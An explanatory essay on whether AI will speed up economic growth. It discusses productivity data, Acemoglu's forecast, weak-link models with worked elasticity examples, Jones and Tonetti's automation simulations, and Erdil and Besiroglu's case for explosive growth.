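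The official figures are too noisy to settle the matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year over the current business cycle. According to Quartz (2026), it grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Revisions are also large. Lichtenberg gives productivity growth in 2024 as 2.3%, while CME Group's *US*, a calendar entry from March 2026, gives it as 3.0%. This difference of 0.7 percentage points is larger than the St. Louis estimate of AI's effect over a whole year.

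Labor productivity growth slowed to 2.1% in 2025, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*, even though AI improved a great deal that year. The Kansas City Fed found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the recent pickup, even as the use of AI spreads. Total factor productivity has hardly grown since a surge after the pandemic, which suggests that workers produce more partly because they have more equipment. The computer boom began the same way, so this doesn't rule out a larger gain later.

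### Acemoglu's forecast

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 1% over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, under which the gain from a small change is the share of work affected multiplied by the average cost saving. He estimated that AI could help with about a fifth of work, measured by wages, and that firms would find it profitable to use for a little under a quarter of that within ten years, or about 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut labour costs for the affected work by about 27%, or total costs by some 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7%.

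Acemoglu's estimate comes to less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his numbers and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over a decade.

If the St. Louis estimate is right, the gain passed Acemoglu's ten-year total within about two years. The comparison is loose because that estimate does not measure total factor productivity, which has shown no clear gain. The executives in Yotzov's survey expected about half a percent a year, which is much closer to Aghion and Bunel's figure. Acemoglu's inputs came from early chatbots, and later systems can do far more of the work. His method also counts only savings on existing work, so it leaves out any effect of faster research.

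### When the slowest task sets the pace

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist reports that Jones uses the accident to explain what economists call weak links. If every part of a job is necessary, doing most parts very well can't make up for doing one badly.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 chapter. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, because the tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest. This is called a Baumol effect, and it could explain why American growth has stayed so steady through more than a century of automation. In the same model, growth can still explode under certain conditions if AI automates research.

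The importance of the slow tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The Cobb-Douglas formula has a σ of 1. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and the benefit of improving only one task eventually runs out.

If a building industry spends equal amounts on design and construction, and σ is one half, its output is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the amount of design and *b* the amount of construction, both 1 at the start.

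| Design | Construction | Output | Design's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 0% |

Even unlimited design only doubles output, unless the designers become builders, which would double the amount of construction too. If design improves by 30% a year and construction by 1%, and everyone stays in their old job, output grows by 14% in the first year, 3% in the tenth and 1.2% in the twentieth. Design is still improving by 30% a year by then, but it adds very little to the industry's growth.

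Serdar Ozkan, who worked on the St. Louis Fed's study of company calls, suggested to Lichtenberg that AI makes its own output less valuable by making it abundant, so some of the gain may never appear in the statistics. The building example may also be the best way to understand this. More buildings go up, so the gain does not disappear, but design's share of spending shrinks until further progress in design adds little to overall growth.

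#### Automating all software, or all office work

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks without limit and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Unlimited output of | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
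| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +240% |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. At that value, unlimited software would produce a one-time increase in GDP of less than 1%, even though AI has made some of its fastest progress in software.

The formula assumes that displaced workers don't move to other tasks, which matters a lot for the second row. If all cognitive workers moved to physical work and doubled the amount done, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. That is still small for an economy with unlimited free cognitive work. Machines and buildings would then be scarce too.

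### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti also used the weak-link model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. They needed the share of tasks that machines did each year, which no statistical office records, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks that an industry needs and to judge how far machines had taken over each one. From its answers, they estimated that machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

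A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

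These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". If automation was really only half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The conclusion that lasting growth requires machines to take over new tasks depends less on these estimates, because a machine that keeps getting better at the same few tasks runs into the same limit as a fax machine.

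#### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate two possible speeds for a future loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research.

If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been at constant growth. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth slowly becomes explosive, passing 6% by 2030 and approaching 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

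Explosive growth also requires machines to be able to do every task eventually. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth ends up at half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. At the historical speed, it would take about 75 years before anyone could tell from growth rates whether such a permanent limit exists. Growth could therefore accelerate or stay slow for decades without showing whether an explosion was coming.

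Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a scenario from Jones and Tonetti in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than they allow.

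### How fast automation would have to spread

A bottleneck task holds the economy back only while people have to do it, so Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if machines keep taking over new tasks quickly enough.

To see how quickly automation must proceed, suppose machines already produce so much in their tasks that only the human tasks limit output. If machines then take over half of the remaining human tasks, the same workers can concentrate on the other half, and output rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−σ)). This factor is 4 with σ = 0.5 and 2.7 with σ = 0.3.

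The share of tasks left to people must therefore halve every 3.8 years for output to grow by 30% a year at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share has halved about every 41 years in American business since 1950. In their computer scenario, it halves every 17 years at first.

If the share of tasks left to people halves at regular intervals, growth is fast but steady. For explosive growth in the strict sense, each halving has to take less time than the last, which happens even if machines take over tasks at a constant pace. Erdil and Besiroglu consider machines that take over 1% of today's tasks every year. The first halving takes 50 years, the next 25 and the one after that 12.5, so growth accelerates. With σ = 0.3, it passes 30% a year only when people do about 5% of tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* also concludes that the great majority of weak links must be removed before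 growth speeds up much.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the loop between automation and research can also speed up automation itself. They give an approximate measure of the loop's strength:

(0.5% + 1.43 × share of remaining human tasks automated per year) / 3%

The 0.5% is people's own improvement, 1.43 is 1/(1−σ), and 3% is the economy's total growth, including population. Growth can explode if the result is above 1, which requires machines to take over about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical rate is 1.7%, so by this measure the American economy has been just below the threshold for decades. However, growth changes extremely slowly this close to the threshold. A more exact calculation gives a strength of 0.95 and an eventual growth rate of 19% a year, but the economy would still be growing by only 2.5% a year in 2075.

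Nobody has measured how quickly AI is taking over tasks across the economy. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic, where the share of model development work that AI did nearly alone rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in five months. At that pace, the share left to people would halve in about a year, much sooner than the 3.8 years above. But this is software work at a company that builds AI, where staff can freely change how they work. For the whole economy to match that pace, AI would have to spread just as fast through hospitals, farms and building sites.

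### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI may become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research depends only on narrow capabilities, so AI research can accelerate while GDP grows at the same rate as before.

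Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of the progress in algorithms reaches them. Suppose that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 0.2% faster, but adds 0.3% less to broad capabilities than the previous 1% gain did. Broad capabilities then improve 0.1% more slowly after each gain. By the time algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient, they are improving four times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are improving half as fast.

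Nobody has measured this 0.3%. The corresponding number looks close to zero on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, since models' scores have risen steadily as the computing power behind them has multiplied. But the index is built from benchmarks, which only test tasks whose answers someone can score, so it may miss the abilities that are falling behind.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. AI learns fastest where a computer can easily check the result, as in programming, games and much of mathematics. Learning to run a business is harder because results take months and have many causes. Data could also be a limit if AI needs examples from the real economy that better algorithms can't produce.

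The two kinds can overlap. An AI that only tries to improve benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while they work. Either discovery could make AI more useful at almost everything, so slow progress in broad capabilities is weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

#### Research that has to wait for the world

Even research outside AI may speed up less than research inside it. Oettl divides research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a solution and testing it. AI has already transformed design in drug discovery and chipmaking. It can screen billions of molecules, and it can lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months. But clinical trials still take more than ten years and a new drug costs about $2 billion to develop, while chipmakers still have to manufacture and test chips.

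Suppose a drug takes four years to design and ten to test. If AI made the design instant, the drug would reach patients in ten years instead of fourteen. AI could also help by proposing drugs that fail less often, or by making trials more efficient. But a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however well AI plans it. In software, nearly every stage happens on a computer, so an AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times.

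Scientific progress also need not rise in proportion to each scientist's output. Oettl describes a 2026 analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%, and scientists engaged 22% less with one another's work. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect. The narrower range of topics still suggests that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data.

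### Human work, scarce inputs and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the claim that AI able to replace most human labour would cause explosive growth. They judged each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it. Several of their replies use the same calculation as the weak-link models, but with numbers more favourable to explosive growth.

People may always want other people to do certain jobs. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet audiences still pay to watch human champions, and many patients may prefer a human therapist. Suppose such jobs make up 10% of today's tasks, machines do unlimited amounts of everything else, and all workers move into the remaining jobs. Output then rises 27-fold with σ = 0.3, 100-fold with σ = 0.5 and more than 2,000-fold with σ = 0.7.

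Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.7 realistic, citing estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 describes how easily one task replaces another, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. Even the 27-fold increase would be enormous, but growth would average 30% a year only if the increase happened within about twelve and a half years. Over fifty years, growth would average about 7% a year.

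Land, energy and other inputs could also run short. Erdil and Besiroglu find that if the return to research is 0.32, growth accelerates as long as a 1% increase in all the inputs that investment can supply raises output by more than 0.68%. Growth can therefore accelerate even if inputs in fixed supply account for up to about a third of production. Only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land is built up, and sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times the energy that people use. These limits leave room for output to grow perhaps a hundredfold, which would take less than 18 years at 30% a year.

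But having room to build does not mean the economy can build quickly. China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its fastest. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow 30% a year, twice China's fastest rate. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to help with the building, which is reasonable if AI includes capable robots but much less so if it mainly writes software.

Regulation could keep people in jobs that machines can do, for example by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments would hold back such a valuable technology for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery to itself by banning machine exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took the machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Britain eventually lifted the bans.

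That example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading between countries. It is weaker evidence of whether a country will allow the technology into its own hospitals or near its own towns. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, cancelled projects totalled $85 billion. If AI progress continues to depend on more computing power, such opposition could slow AI research as well as the use of AI.

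Automation may also take a long time. If it made the economy 10,000 times larger over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year, below the 30% threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, and over 30 years the same increase would average 36% a year. They wrote this in 2023, with little evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI. Aakash Kalyani, another economist on the St. Louis Fed study, says new technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms.

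Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, provided AI able to do most human work arrives by then. They warn against treating the nine objections as independent, because many depend on the same unknowns. If σ is low, for instance, regulation, human preferences and unreliable AI all become stronger obstacles, since each can hold back the rest of the economy by keeping just a few tasks from being automated. All three become weaker if machines turn out to be very good at finding ways around bottlenecks.
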